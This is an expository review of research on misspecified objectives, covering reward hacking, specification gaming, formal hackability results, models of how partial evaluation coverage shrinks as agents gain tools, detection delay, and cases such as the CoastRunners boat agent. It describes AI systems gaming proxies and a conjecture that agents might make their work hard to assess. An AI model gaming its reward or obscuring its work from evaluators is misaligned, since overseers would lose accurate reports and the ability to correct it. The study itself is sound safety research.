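# How task and environment complexity change the consequences of misspecified objectives in machine learning

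## What a misspecified objective is, and how its consequences can be measured

A machine-learning system learns by raising a score that its designers choose. The score is nearly always a stand-in for something they cannot measure directly. For example, a video site counts minutes watched because it cannot measure satisfaction directly. An objective is misspecified when the score ranks some outcomes differently from the thing it stands for.

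Many researchers expect misspecified objectives to do more harm as tasks and environments become more complex. They expect the mismatch to show quickly and do little harm in a small, closed application, but to stay hidden longer and do more harm in long tasks and open environments. Testing this requires definitions of "complex" and "harm", which are both harder to define than they seem.

### A robot that hides the clutter

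*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about surprising AI behaviour, mentions a household robot. Its owners want a clean house with everything where it belongs. This is the *intended objective*, which some papers call the true reward. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Suppose its designers reward it for reducing visible clutter. That reward is the *proxy objective*. A robot that shoves toys under a table and plates into the wrong cabinet scores as well as one that puts everything away, and it scores better if there is even a small bonus for speed. Scoring well on the proxy objective through behaviour that fails the intended one is called *reward hacking*, or specification gaming.

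*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines misspecification formally. In its notation, x is the situation, y is what the system does, r\*(x, y) is the value of that behaviour under the intended objective, and r̃(x, y) is its proxy score. The proxy is misspecified if it doesn't rank behaviours in the same order as r\*. The paper also defines a "proxy gap", r\* − r̃, but the ordering matters more, because doubling every score changes the gap without changing which behaviour scores highest. The harm comes from pairs of behaviours that the two measures rank in opposite order, such as tidying up and only making things look tidy.

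A misspecified proxy can be harmless for a long time. A clumsy cleaning robot that has never tried hiding the mess will clean it up, because nothing else it has tried raises its score. Whether the proxy causes harm depends largely on *optimisation pressure*, which is how thoroughly a system searches for behaviour that scores well. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

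*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns in training and "specification gaming" for what it does after deployment. The behaviour can be identical, but the consequences usually differ, since a hack in training wastes computing time and the same hack in deployment harms whoever relied on the result.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, and the resulting behaviour can look like the effect of a misspecified objective, where the reward itself is wrong. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) rewarded a game-playing agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, although the reward was still for reaching the coin.

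### Three ways to get the objective wrong

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on deliberately faulty rewards in simulators of traffic and other problems, and sorted the faults into three kinds.

Designers can list the right things but weigh them wrongly, which Pan and colleagues call misweighting. A robot that loses one point for a broken glass and gains two for every minute saved will break glasses to save time. In what the paper calls an ontological misspecification, designers measure the wrong concept, such as visible clutter instead of disorder. In a scope error, they measure the right thing but cover too little of it. If the robot's only camera is in the living room, clutter builds up in the bedroom. The paper's example of a scope error is a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

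These types of misspecification probably differ in how long they stay hidden, though Pan and colleagues did not classify them for that purpose. When the weights are wrong, the score still counts broken glass, so anyone who reads its components separately can see the breakage increase. A scope error is harder to detect this way because the harm occurs where nobody is measuring it.

Some objectives omit nearly everything that matters. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its path. The paper classes this as a "negative side effect", separate from reward hacking, because the robot isn't gaming its reward. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a large environment contains many other things the robot could damage. *Coverage* is the share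 of what matters about an output that the evaluation checks. It shrinks as the environment grows unless somebody adds checks at the same pace.

### What "complex" can mean

Task complexity is about what an honest solution requires, and environment complexity is about what the system can affect. Between them they cover at least six properties:

- The length of the honest solution. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, count the fewest effective actions an optimal solver would need, which comes to eight for finding and buying headphones under $200 online. An agent that fumbles through fifty actions on a simple job has not made the job long. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, use human working time instead, from three seconds for spotting a shell script among four file names to eight hours for a serious piece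 of programming.
- The number of interacting parts. "If A holds do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" has more structure than a straight sequence of the same length.
- The number of available actions and tools. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) contrasts a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes them. The underlying model could be the same.
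- The presence of other agents, who may cooperate or may exploit every weakness.
- Openness to the outside world. A simulated environment usually has a reset button. In a "mediated" one the system acts only through people, and in a physical one changes persist and some are irreversible.
- The difficulty of checking the result. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores this from 1, where even rare experts disagree and there is nothing to inspect, to 10, where a program can settle the matter.

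Different kinds of complexity can vary independently. A game of chess is long and has an opponent, but its environment is closed and a few lines of code can determine who won. Deleting a company's customer records takes only one step but can do serious harm. An answer to a question about a rash may be only a paragraph long, but checking it may take a specialist and several weeks.

In practice, task length and messiness tend to increase together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Kwa and colleagues, at the evaluation organisation METR, rated tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including irreversible mistakes, a changing environment, adversaries, and the lack of any way for the agent to check its answer. One factor is partly about whether a solution could meet the stated conditions and still miss the spirit of the task, which is close to whether there is room for reward hacking. Messier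 tasks tended to be longer, and very few short tasks scored high on messiness, so an effect attributed to task length may be due to messiness instead.

A change that makes a task harder for people may make it easier for a model. In one file-search task, Kwa and colleagues scrambled the file and folder names and made the prompt vaguer. Human working time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, while the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, rose from 34% to 50%. The model did worse on the original version because that prompt named a report in a way that did not match its file name, and the model often searched for the literal string. This was a single task with an unusual cause, but it is a reason not to assume that human working time measures difficulty for a model.

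Making a system more capable may well lead it to hack more, but it does not make the task more complex. Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, which depends on model size, training steps, and the action and observation spaces. The action space, however, is also part of the environment. A robot with finer control of its fingers is more capable and also has more available actions, so capability and complexity overlap as explanations for any increase in hacking, however they are defined.

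### Counting the damage

*Damage* is the loss measured by the intended objective, including harm to third parties. *Detection delay* is the time between the start of the unintended behaviour and its recognition by someone able to correct it. A customer who notices the problem and cannot reach anybody does not stop the clock. A simple account ties the two together:

damage = (harm per unit of time, per person or system) × (number reached) × (detection delay) + (harm that cannot be undone)

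The last term includes only losses not already counted in the product. The following two systems and all their numbers are invented. The first is a set of warehouse robot arms scored on parcels moved per hour, so they handle fragile goods roughly. A supervisor walks past as they work. The second is a tax helper scored on user ratings, so it gives pleasant answers that cost people small deductions.

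| | Warehouse arms | Tax helper |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per day, per arm or user | €1,200 | €0.02 |
| Number reached | 4 | 2,000,000 |
| Detection delay | 3 hours | 300 days |
| Harm that cannot be undone | €200 | €1,000,000 |
| Damage | €800 | €13,000,000 |

The tax helper does 60,000 times less damage per person per day, but about 16,000 times more in total. Catching the problem within three hours would have reduced the recurring part of that damage from €12 million to €5,000. The largest factor in the table is the number of users, two million, which is not a kind of complexity, since even a one-line answer can reach millions of people. When complex systems are found to have done more damage, the reason may be that they had more users.

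The formula is crude because it assumes a constant rate of harm, and some failures reinforce themselves. Amodei and colleagues describe an ad-placement program that shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular still. If harm compounds like that, doubling the delay more than doubles the damage. Fast detection also does little to reduce the last term, since records deleted without a backup are lost immediately.

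Delay and damage also need to be measured separately in real cases. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes how Amazon used the résumés of people it had already hired to train a tool for rating job applicants. After several months, engineers found that the tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The delay was long, but the damage cannot be quantified because it is unclear how much Amazon ever used the tool.

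### The claim from 2016

The best-known statement of the link with complexity comes from Amodei and colleagues, who thought reward hacking "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". They based this partly on an analogy with software. The chance of a bug rises greatly with the complexity of a program, and they argued that the chance of a viable hack also rises greatly as the agent and its available strategies grow more complex. For example, if each part of a system independently has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of containing an exploitable flaw, the chance of at least one flaw is about 10% with ten parts and 63% with a hundred.

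The analogy is weaker than it first appears because it only concerns whether a hack exists. The system still has to find the hack, and the hack has to yield more reward than doing the task as intended. Large programs also often come with more tests than small ones. In addition, the phrase "agents and environments" combines two factors that a test has to separate.

The claim is also only about how often reward hacking occurs. In the same passage, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests more tentatively that reward hacking could become more severe as reward functions grow more complicated and agents act over longer periods, and that people often miss it inside a larger system. The paper expects modest trouble in the relatively simple systems of 2016, such as an ad-placement loop that loses some revenue until someone replaces it. It supports all of these claims with reasons and examples, but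 no measurements.

Rudner and Toner, writing for policymakers, argued that in "simple, circumscribed applications" people will often detect specification problems quickly, and the problems they miss are likely to do limited damage. In more complex environments and tasks, they wrote, such problems "may begin to bite". They worried about slow, subtle faults that appear only over long periods or at large scale, so the number of users matters as well as complexity.

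The frequency of hacks, the delay in detecting them and the damage from each one need separate tests because they can change independently. For example, hacks could become more common while engineers still caught each one the same day, or they could become rarer but more damaging.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can use mathematical models to work out what follows from stated assumptions, and to separate complexity from other factors more cleanly than they could in any real system. But a real system may not meet those assumptions.

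Anecdotes from games and simulators, such as the boat-race agent that circled for points and never finished, prove that such failures can happen. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 of these anecdotes, 16 of them newly reported by the scientists involved, and mostly excluded tests designed to see whether a model would misbehave. Because they selected for surprising behaviour, their collection can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur. It also necessarily omits hacks that nobody noticed, so the longest detection delays are missing.

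Controlled experiments can measure the *exploit rate*, the share of runs in which a system took a shortcut around its task. Researchers often establish this rate with *held-out tests*, which the system never sees while it works. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, says that any report of an exploit rate should state the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, who decided what counted as an exploit and by what rule, and whether the behaviour persisted once the loophole was closed. The survey does not infer a general effect of scale from rates that differ between models. It does cite a suggestive comparison in which, under one benchmark's protocol, DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero, a version of the same model with added reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%.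 Because both models were tested on the same benchmark, growing task complexity is a poor explanation for the difference.

Experiments are weakest at measuring how long a failure takes to detect, because a researcher who planted the flaw and can compute the intended objective at any moment knows about the failure at once. They also usually measure damage as a number in a simulator.

Measuring real-world harm and how long it takes to develop requires studies of products in use and reports of incidents. Product studies can cover many people, but they rarely include a comparison group that used the same system with a better objective. Incident reports sometimes give times to the hour, but they cover only the failures that came to light, and the company whose system caused the problem often wrote the report.

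## What mathematical models predict about damage and detection

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" compares reward hacks to software bugs, which gives a reason to expect more hacks in complex systems, but the comparison doesn't predict how long hacks will go undetected or how much damage they will do. Mathematical models can go further because their assumptions are explicit, so a reader can change one at a time and see how the result changes. In the models below, damage depends less on the size of a task than on how much the proxy objective leaves out, how bad the omitted things can get, and how much weight the system gives to things nobody checks.

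### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. A policy, written π, is a complete rule for how a system behaves. J₁(π) is the average total reward that the policy earns under the intended objective, and J₂(π) is what it earns under the proxy. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

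J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from policy π′ to policy π raises the proxy score but lowers the intended objective. If no pair of policies has this property, the proxy is *unhackable*.

In one example, a robot can clean any combination of the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and its owners value all three rooms equally. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. It prefers one plan to another only when the first cleans at least one more of the counted rooms, and the second plan can make up at most one room by cleaning the kitchen, so the owners never consider the preferred plan worse. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owners would rather have two clean rooms than one.

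The paper considers at most three rooms, but the same reasoning works for any number. If the rooms are equally valuable, designers can safely leave out at most one, however large the house is. A safe proxy therefore has to cover two thirds of the rooms in a three-room house and 99% in a hundred-room house. So a larger task may require a more complete proxy.

Even the safe proxy becomes unsafe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, so it averages 0.5 on both objectives. Another cleans the attic 40% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The second policy scores only 0.4 on the proxy, but the owners value it at 1.4. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when a system can choose from all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the intended objective does, or if one of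 the two objectives gives every policy the same value.

The proof assumes almost nothing about the environment except that it has finitely many states and actions, so it applies to a two-state toy environment as well as to a simulated city. Nearly every proxy is hackable in both, so we cannot tell whether complexity makes misspecification worse by asking only whether a proxy is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that for a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the intended ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later found a minor exception, in which the policies differ along only one dimension.

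A hackable proxy may never be hacked, because the definition of hackability counts every pair of policies, including pairs that no search would come across. For example, a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing score hackable. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so this policy is no reason to worry about the robot. The attic-only proxy may also be harmless in practice. A robot that starts by cleaning nothing and learns to clean the attic has made the house cleaner, and nothing in the example stops it from cleaning the other rooms too.

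Whether a system finds a hack depends partly on how hard it searches. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) discusses best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and a scoring program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose, for illustration, that one answer in a thousand contains a hack that the scoring program overrates. The chance of generating at least one such answer is 0.1% with one attempt, about 10% with a hundred and 63% with a thousand, although the task, environment and proxy stay the same. If an experiment allows more attempts on harder tasks, researchers could therefore mistake the effect of optimisation pressure for an effect of complexity.

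Skalse and colleagues also describe how a hackable proxy might delay detection. They are concerned about simple behaviours that serve the intended objective well but have a low proxy score. A system may find these early in training, while the proxy score and the real result are still improving together, and its designers may come to trust the proxy. Further optimisation then raises the proxy score but worsens the real result. The definition of hackability does not include time, so it cannot predict how long the designers would keep trusting the proxy.

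Task length matters more directly in a related problem, where an agent has the right reward but plans with an imperfect model of its environment. A plan may then score well in the model but poorly in the real environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a planning length within which no reversal will exceed a tolerance that designers choose. Intuitively, length matters because small errors accumulate over a long plan. Plans longer than the safe horizon lack this guarantee, but they will not necessarily fail.

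### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

In the three-room house, cleaning the attic takes nothing away from the kitchen. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the case where resources are limited, so a system can neglect one thing to improve another.

In the model, people care about L attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L, and more of each is better. The intended objective is their satisfaction, U(s). A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, represents limited resources such as money, time or attention. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ. The designers give a robot a proxy that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise the proxy until it gets as close as possible to the highest score that the constraint allows.

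By Theorem 1, if this process settles down, every unnamed attribute ends up at its floor. To see why, suppose an unnamed attribute were still above its floor. The robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources for a named attribute. This would raise the score, so the process could not have settled yet.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome isn't necessarily bad. If the floor for an unnamed attribute is comfortable, or people gain enough from the named ones, they may still come out ahead. Theorem 2 identifies when they do not. The condition is that, for every level of satisfaction u, the set

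{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which here means that it does not stretch to infinity in any direction. In words, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or something people dislike. When this holds, and the floor of some unnamed attribute is low enough, optimising the proxy eventually brings satisfaction down to u or below. This is true for any u, however low, and for any proxy that leaves something out. The theorem also runs the other way. If the condition fails, some incomplete proxy exists that a robot can optimise without this loss.

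The condition fails, for example, when there are two attributes, people value a unit of each equally, and the robot can always exchange a unit of one for a unit of the other. The robot can then put everything into the attribute it was told to raise, and people lose nothing. Real preferences rarely work like this. The first hour of entertainment in an evening is usually worth more than the sixth, and the sixth may take an hour away from sleep. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, given some technical assumptions, the condition holds if each additional unit of an attribute benefits people less or requires giving up more of something else.

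### A recommendation system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total satisfaction is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real engagement ranking.

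Assume no attribute can fall below zero. The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5, because 4 × 5² = 100. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are both 7.07 and the other two are zero, for a total of 14.1.

The table shows one possible path to that result. The starting point is invented but matches the paper's description of a system that begins with plenty of diversity and well-being.

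| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Total satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 6.78 | 2.00 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system makes people better off at first, because it starts with too little revenue and engagement. Satisfaction peaks when the score reaches 10 and then declines, but it doesn't drop below its original level until the score has completed 94% of its rise. Until then, anyone who compared the new system with the old one would conclude that it was an improvement, even after satisfaction had started to fall. They could see the problem earlier by tracking diversity and well-being, but the designers left those out because they are hard to measure.

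The paper works this example only for four attributes. If L increases to 100 while the limit on the squares and the two named attributes stay the same, the best possible total rises to 100, with each attribute at 1. The proxy's optimum is still 14.1, so the system would deliver only 14% of the best total, down from 71% with four attributes.

The extension adds 96 attributes and leaves all of them out of the proxy, so it doesn't show that complexity by itself increases the damage. In this example the system delivers a fraction √(J/L) of the best total, where L is the number of attributes and J is the number included in the proxy, so the loss depends only on the share of attributes that the proxy includes. If the designers include 50 of 100 attributes, the system delivers 71% of the best total, the same as with two of four. If they leave out a single attribute, the loss falls from 13% with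 four attributes to 0.5% with a hundred.

Theorem 2 seems to imply the opposite, since omitting one attribute is enough for unlimited losses, whatever L is. The results differ because a neglected attribute can do only limited harm when every floor is zero, while the theorem allows an attribute to fall without limit. For a household robot, the dust on a bookshelf is an attribute with a high floor, while whether the gas is on has a very low one.

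Complexity can therefore affect the result only through what the objective omits. A larger task gives designers more to forget and more that they cannot measure, and a more open environment may contain attributes that can fall to lower values. These expectations are plausible, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that J is smaller than L and do not model how the gap grows.

### Updating the proxy before the harm grows

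Designers usually revisit an objective after setting it, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analysed a version of their model in which a person checks on the robot at regular intervals of length δ. At each check the person sees everything that has happened so far and can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

This does not help against the worst possible robot, which could destroy a huge amount of an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain in a named one before the first check. The only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately. The paper therefore assumes that the robot is "efficient", meaning that it may shift resources from unnamed attributes to named ones but doesn't waste them.

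With an efficient robot, the person can guarantee progress by choosing the right attributes to name. The paper defines the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the extra satisfaction from raising it slightly, divided by the resources this uses:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of attribute i is 1/(2sᵢ), so an attribute is more sensitive when there is less of it. At the start of the table, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 0.25, and diversity and well-being each have 0.07, so naming revenue and engagement is the right choice. By the second row, all four sensitivities are equal, and the person should stop. By the third row, diversity and well-being are more sensitive, so a person who arrives late should name those two instead.

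Theorem 3 shows that if the proxy names the J most sensitive attributes, any increase in the score also increases satisfaction, as long as the world stays close enough to where it was when the person chose the proxy. The remaining question is whether the person checks again before the robot leaves that safe region. If the region extends a distance r in every direction and the robot changes the world at a speed of at most ε, the robot stays inside it whenever

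δ × ε < r

For example, if r = 1 and the system moves 0.1 units a day, the person has to check at least every ten days. If a more capable system moves ten times faster, they have to check every day, even though the task is the same. This is the closest these models come to predicting detection delay. It gives the longest acceptable delay but doesn't predict how long the designers will actually take.

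The guarantee also relies on assumptions that remove most of the difficulty of detection. The person has to see the whole state of the world, including the attributes that the proxy leaves out, and has to know which attributes currently matter most. In the recommendation example, the designers would have to measure community well-being accurately every few days, although the paper describes it as "extremely challenging to measure". The person also has to react in time, and the robot must not interfere with the person's attempts to change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge these last two requirements and list limits on human rationality as a subject for future work.

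The paper also analyzes a robot that leaves every unnamed attribute unchanged. Any gain in the robot's score is then a real gain, so frequent checks are unnecessary. But the robot would have to avoid side effects on a large and unknown set of things, which gets harder as the environment grows. The paper predicts that this will remain difficult in practice.

### More tools and fewer checks

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave open how the number of omissions depends on complexity. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) tried to derive this relationship for AI agents that use tools, such as a web browser, a calendar or a payment system.

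In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that employees with several duties shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang apply this result to an agent that divides a limited amount of effort among N qualities of its work. Each quality improves with effort, but with diminishing returns. The designers value quality i with weight wᵢ, but they evaluate only K of the N qualities and reward each of those with weight rᵢ.

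The agent behaves as if it were following a mixture of the reward and the designers' real values. A number λ, between 0 and 1, describes the mixture:

- For a checked quality, the agent's weight is λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ.
- For an unchecked quality, the agent's weight is (1 − λ)wᵢ.

An agent with a low λ largely shares its designers' values, and one with a high λ mostly works for the score. The *distortion index* of a quality is the weight the agent gives it divided by the weight the designers give it. For example, if λ = 0.5 and the evaluation rewards every checked quality at its true value, the index is 1 for checked qualities and 0.5 for unchecked ones. Wang and Huang prove that whenever the evaluation leaves out some qualities, the agent puts too little effort into them and the overall result is worse than it could be.

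They then ask what happens when the agent gets more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality, which is whether the agent uses that tool correctly. Some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent correctly passes the output of one tool to the other. If a fraction a of all pairs interact in this way, an agent with T tools has at least

N = T + a × T(T − 1)/2

qualities that matter. The second term grows with the square of T. Wang and Huang argue that checks will not keep up. Connecting one more tool costs about the same each time, but testing it against all the existing tools gets more expensive with every tool already there.

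Suppose that half of all pairs interact, so a = 0.5, and that the designers write one check per tool.

| Tools | Qualities that matter | Checks | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 80% |
| 10 | 32.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 50 | 662.5 | 50 | 7.5% |

On average, the eleventh tool adds six new qualities to check and the fifty-first adds 26, so the designers fall further behind with each tool. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero as the number of tools, T, grows, provided that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of T. This part of the argument is sound, given the assumptions.

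### How much the missing checks matter

This measure of coverage counts all qualities as equally important, so it can overstate or understate the problem. In the 50-tool example, more than 90% of the qualities are interactions between tools. If each interaction matters a tenth as much as using a single tool correctly, the checks cover 45% of what matters instead of 7.5%. If each matters a thousandth as much, they cover 99%. Designers will probably also check the most important qualities first. But some interactions may matter much more than using a single tool correctly. An agent that can read private files and send emails can leak those files, which neither tool could do alone, and this interaction may matter more than everything else put together.

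Wang and Huang's result assumes that the same fraction of tool pairs interacts regardless of the number of tools, which is also open to question. They reasonably rule out a = 0, because an agent whose tools never interact would gain nothing from having them together, but the fraction could still fall as tools are added. A new weather service may interact with the calendar and the travel planner but not with the other 47 tools. If each tool interacts with only four others, there are 2T interactions and 3T qualities, so one check per tool covers a third of the qualities whether the agent has ten tools or 500. Interactions among three or more tools would lower coverage again, but Wang and Huang's formula, which is a minimum, leaves these out.

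The most serious problem is that Wang and Huang's proof does not establish their claim that hacking becomes more severe "structurally and without bound" as tools are added. The proof relies on an earlier proposition to show that distortion rises as coverage falls, but that proposition shows only that some distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete.

Under the paper's own formulas, adding tools increases the number of neglected qualities but does not make the agent undervalue any one of them more. The distortion index of an unchecked quality is 1 − λ, which does not depend on the number of tools. If the designers checked nothing, the agent would weight every quality at (1 − λ)wᵢ. These weights are proportional to the designers' own, so the agent would divide its effort exactly as they would like.

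This example of the pattern assumes that all qualities are equally valuable, that the evaluation rewards the checked ones at their true value, and that quality is the square root of effort. These choices are not from the paper, but they fit its assumptions. The table shows the share of the best possible result that the designers lose, again with a = 0.5 and one check per tool.

| Tools | Coverage | Loss if λ = 0.5 | Loss if λ = 0.9 | Loss as λ approaches 1 |
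|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 10.6% |
| 10 | 31% | 5.7% | 32.8% | 44.5% |
| 50 | 7.5% | 2.9% | 42.3% | 72.5% |
| 500 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 19.8% | 91.1% |

When λ is 0.5, the relative loss rises and then falls as tools are added, and it is smaller with 50 tools than with ten. With ten tools, the agent spends 64% of its effort on the checked qualities. With 50 tools, it still favours them, but they make up such a small share of all the qualities that they receive only 25% of its effort. It divides the rest among the unchecked qualities as the designers would want. The absolute loss in this example keeps growing towards a limit, because more tools make more value available.

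In the last column, by contrast, λ is close to 1, so the agent ignores nearly everything that nobody checks, and its losses approach 100% as tools are added. Under these assumptions, the calculation matches the recommendation example and follows the same √(J/L) rule, with K checks in place of J named attributes. The two models predict different effects of complexity because they assume different agents. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot gives no weight to anything outside its proxy, while Wang and Huang's agent partly shares its designers' values.

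Wang and Huang measure capability by an agent's budget of effort. Changing this budget doesn't change any percentage in the table, so in this case a more capable agent loses the same share of a larger total. The effect of adding tools depends heavily on λ, which they propose to estimate by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation.

An agent under no evaluation is unlikely to behave perfectly. Designers instil their values in an agent largely through training, which depends on evaluation, so λ may well rise as coverage falls. That would bring the results closer to the last column and to Wang and Huang's conclusion. But they treat λ as fixed, so their proof cannot rely on such a rise.

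### Whether one overall score would solve the problem

Designers could judge the final result as a whole instead of checking each interaction separately. If an agent uses 20 tools to organise a conference, the organiser can ask whether the conference went well.

Wang and Huang anticipate this objection. They reply that a single overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback (K = 1), however sophisticated the evaluator is, and that compressing all the qualities into one number loses as much information as possible. The agent can improve in the direction the score rewards, but every other direction is uncontrolled.

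This reply is mistaken because the amount of information in a score does not determine whether it ranks results correctly. As Wahi points out, a single number can perfectly represent the ordering that a task needs. The designers' objective in Wang and Huang's model is such a number, a weighted sum of all the qualities. An evaluator that reported this sum would direct the agent's effort exactly where the designers want it. The "uncontrolled" directions would do no harm, because moving along them leaves the sum unchanged.

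In practice, the difficulty is finding an evaluator that can score accurately. Wahi describes a production system in which a prompt change raised the pass rate for explanations, as judged by another model, from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had simply adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects had not improved. An overall score for a long task must cover far more than one explanation, and some of the consequences may not be visible at the time of scoring. For example, the conference organiser may not find out for months that the agent signed a bad contract. Complexity may therefore make overall scores less accurate, but whether it does depends on how good the evaluators are and can't be determined by counting dimensions.

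### Predictions that still need a test

Wang and Huang derive the prediction that if the same model is given more tools, the qualities that nobody evaluates should get worse. Researchers could test this by varying the number of tools, keeping the model fixed and measuring the unevaluated qualities separately. This would separate the effect of a more complex environment from that of a more capable system, which most comparisons between models cannot do.

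Wang and Huang left this experiment to future work, and nobody appears to have published it since. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that use tools over several steps, but its controlled comparison, between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, varies the training and not the tools. Experiments with coding agents have measured how the gap between results on visible and hidden tests changes as a program grows, but program size is a different kind of complexity.

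The distortion index is also untested as a forecast. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, implemented it as software that estimates which qualities a reward model fails to cover. Nadaf proposes training a reward model with one quality missing, training an agent on that model, and checking whether the missing quality is the one that deteriorates. The paper lists this experiment as not yet run.

Wang and Huang also conjecture, without proving it, that an agent might eventually weaken the evaluation itself. More capable agents produce longer and more intricate work, which is harder to assess, so the same checks may catch less of what matters. Past some level of capability, an agent might gain more by making its work hard to assess than by improving it, and further increases in capability could then leave the designers worse off. Their model covers only a single period, so it cannot predict how long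 such a decline would go unnoticed.

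## Reports from games and simulated robots

The models above predict what a misspecified objective can do, but not how long people will take to notice. Researchers who train agents in games and simulators have described many real failures, and some have explained how they found the problem. Nearly all these cases are from before 2025, so they are not a guide to how often current systems hack their rewards.

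### CoastRunners

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

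The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It turned in a large circle, timing its movements to knock over each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players. No boat could have scored as much by completing the course normally, so training a more skilled agent on the same score would not have favored finishing either.

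OpenAI did not report who noticed the circling or how long it took. Someone who saw only the score would have inferred superhuman racing, but a few seconds of video were enough to see that something was wrong. OpenAI called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game and did not quantify its consequences, which were presumably some lost computing time and a benchmark entry that didn't measure racing.

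The failure also depended on the map. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the course had lacked the lagoon or if its targets had been placed slightly differently. A designer who read only the scoring rule could therefore have missed the problem. Larger environments may contain more places where an agent can exploit the scoring rule, although one game is not enough evidence for that.

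### A boat race on 25 squares

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents much smaller environments for studying such failures. Each gridworld is a board of at most ten squares by ten, on which an agent moves one square at a time. It resets after at most 100 steps.

One game is a boat race on a five-by-five grid, where four arrows mark the clockwise direction around a central wall. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reuses this environment and gives the scoring. Each step subtracts one point, and entering an arrow square in the marked direction adds three. A lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping on and off a single arrow four times also takes eight steps and earns 4 points.

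The hack gives the agent no more reward than completing laps as intended. Agents trained on this proxy still find the hack by themselves, probably because two moves are easier to learn than eight. Designers would miss this if they checked only that the hack doesn't give more reward than the intended behavior.

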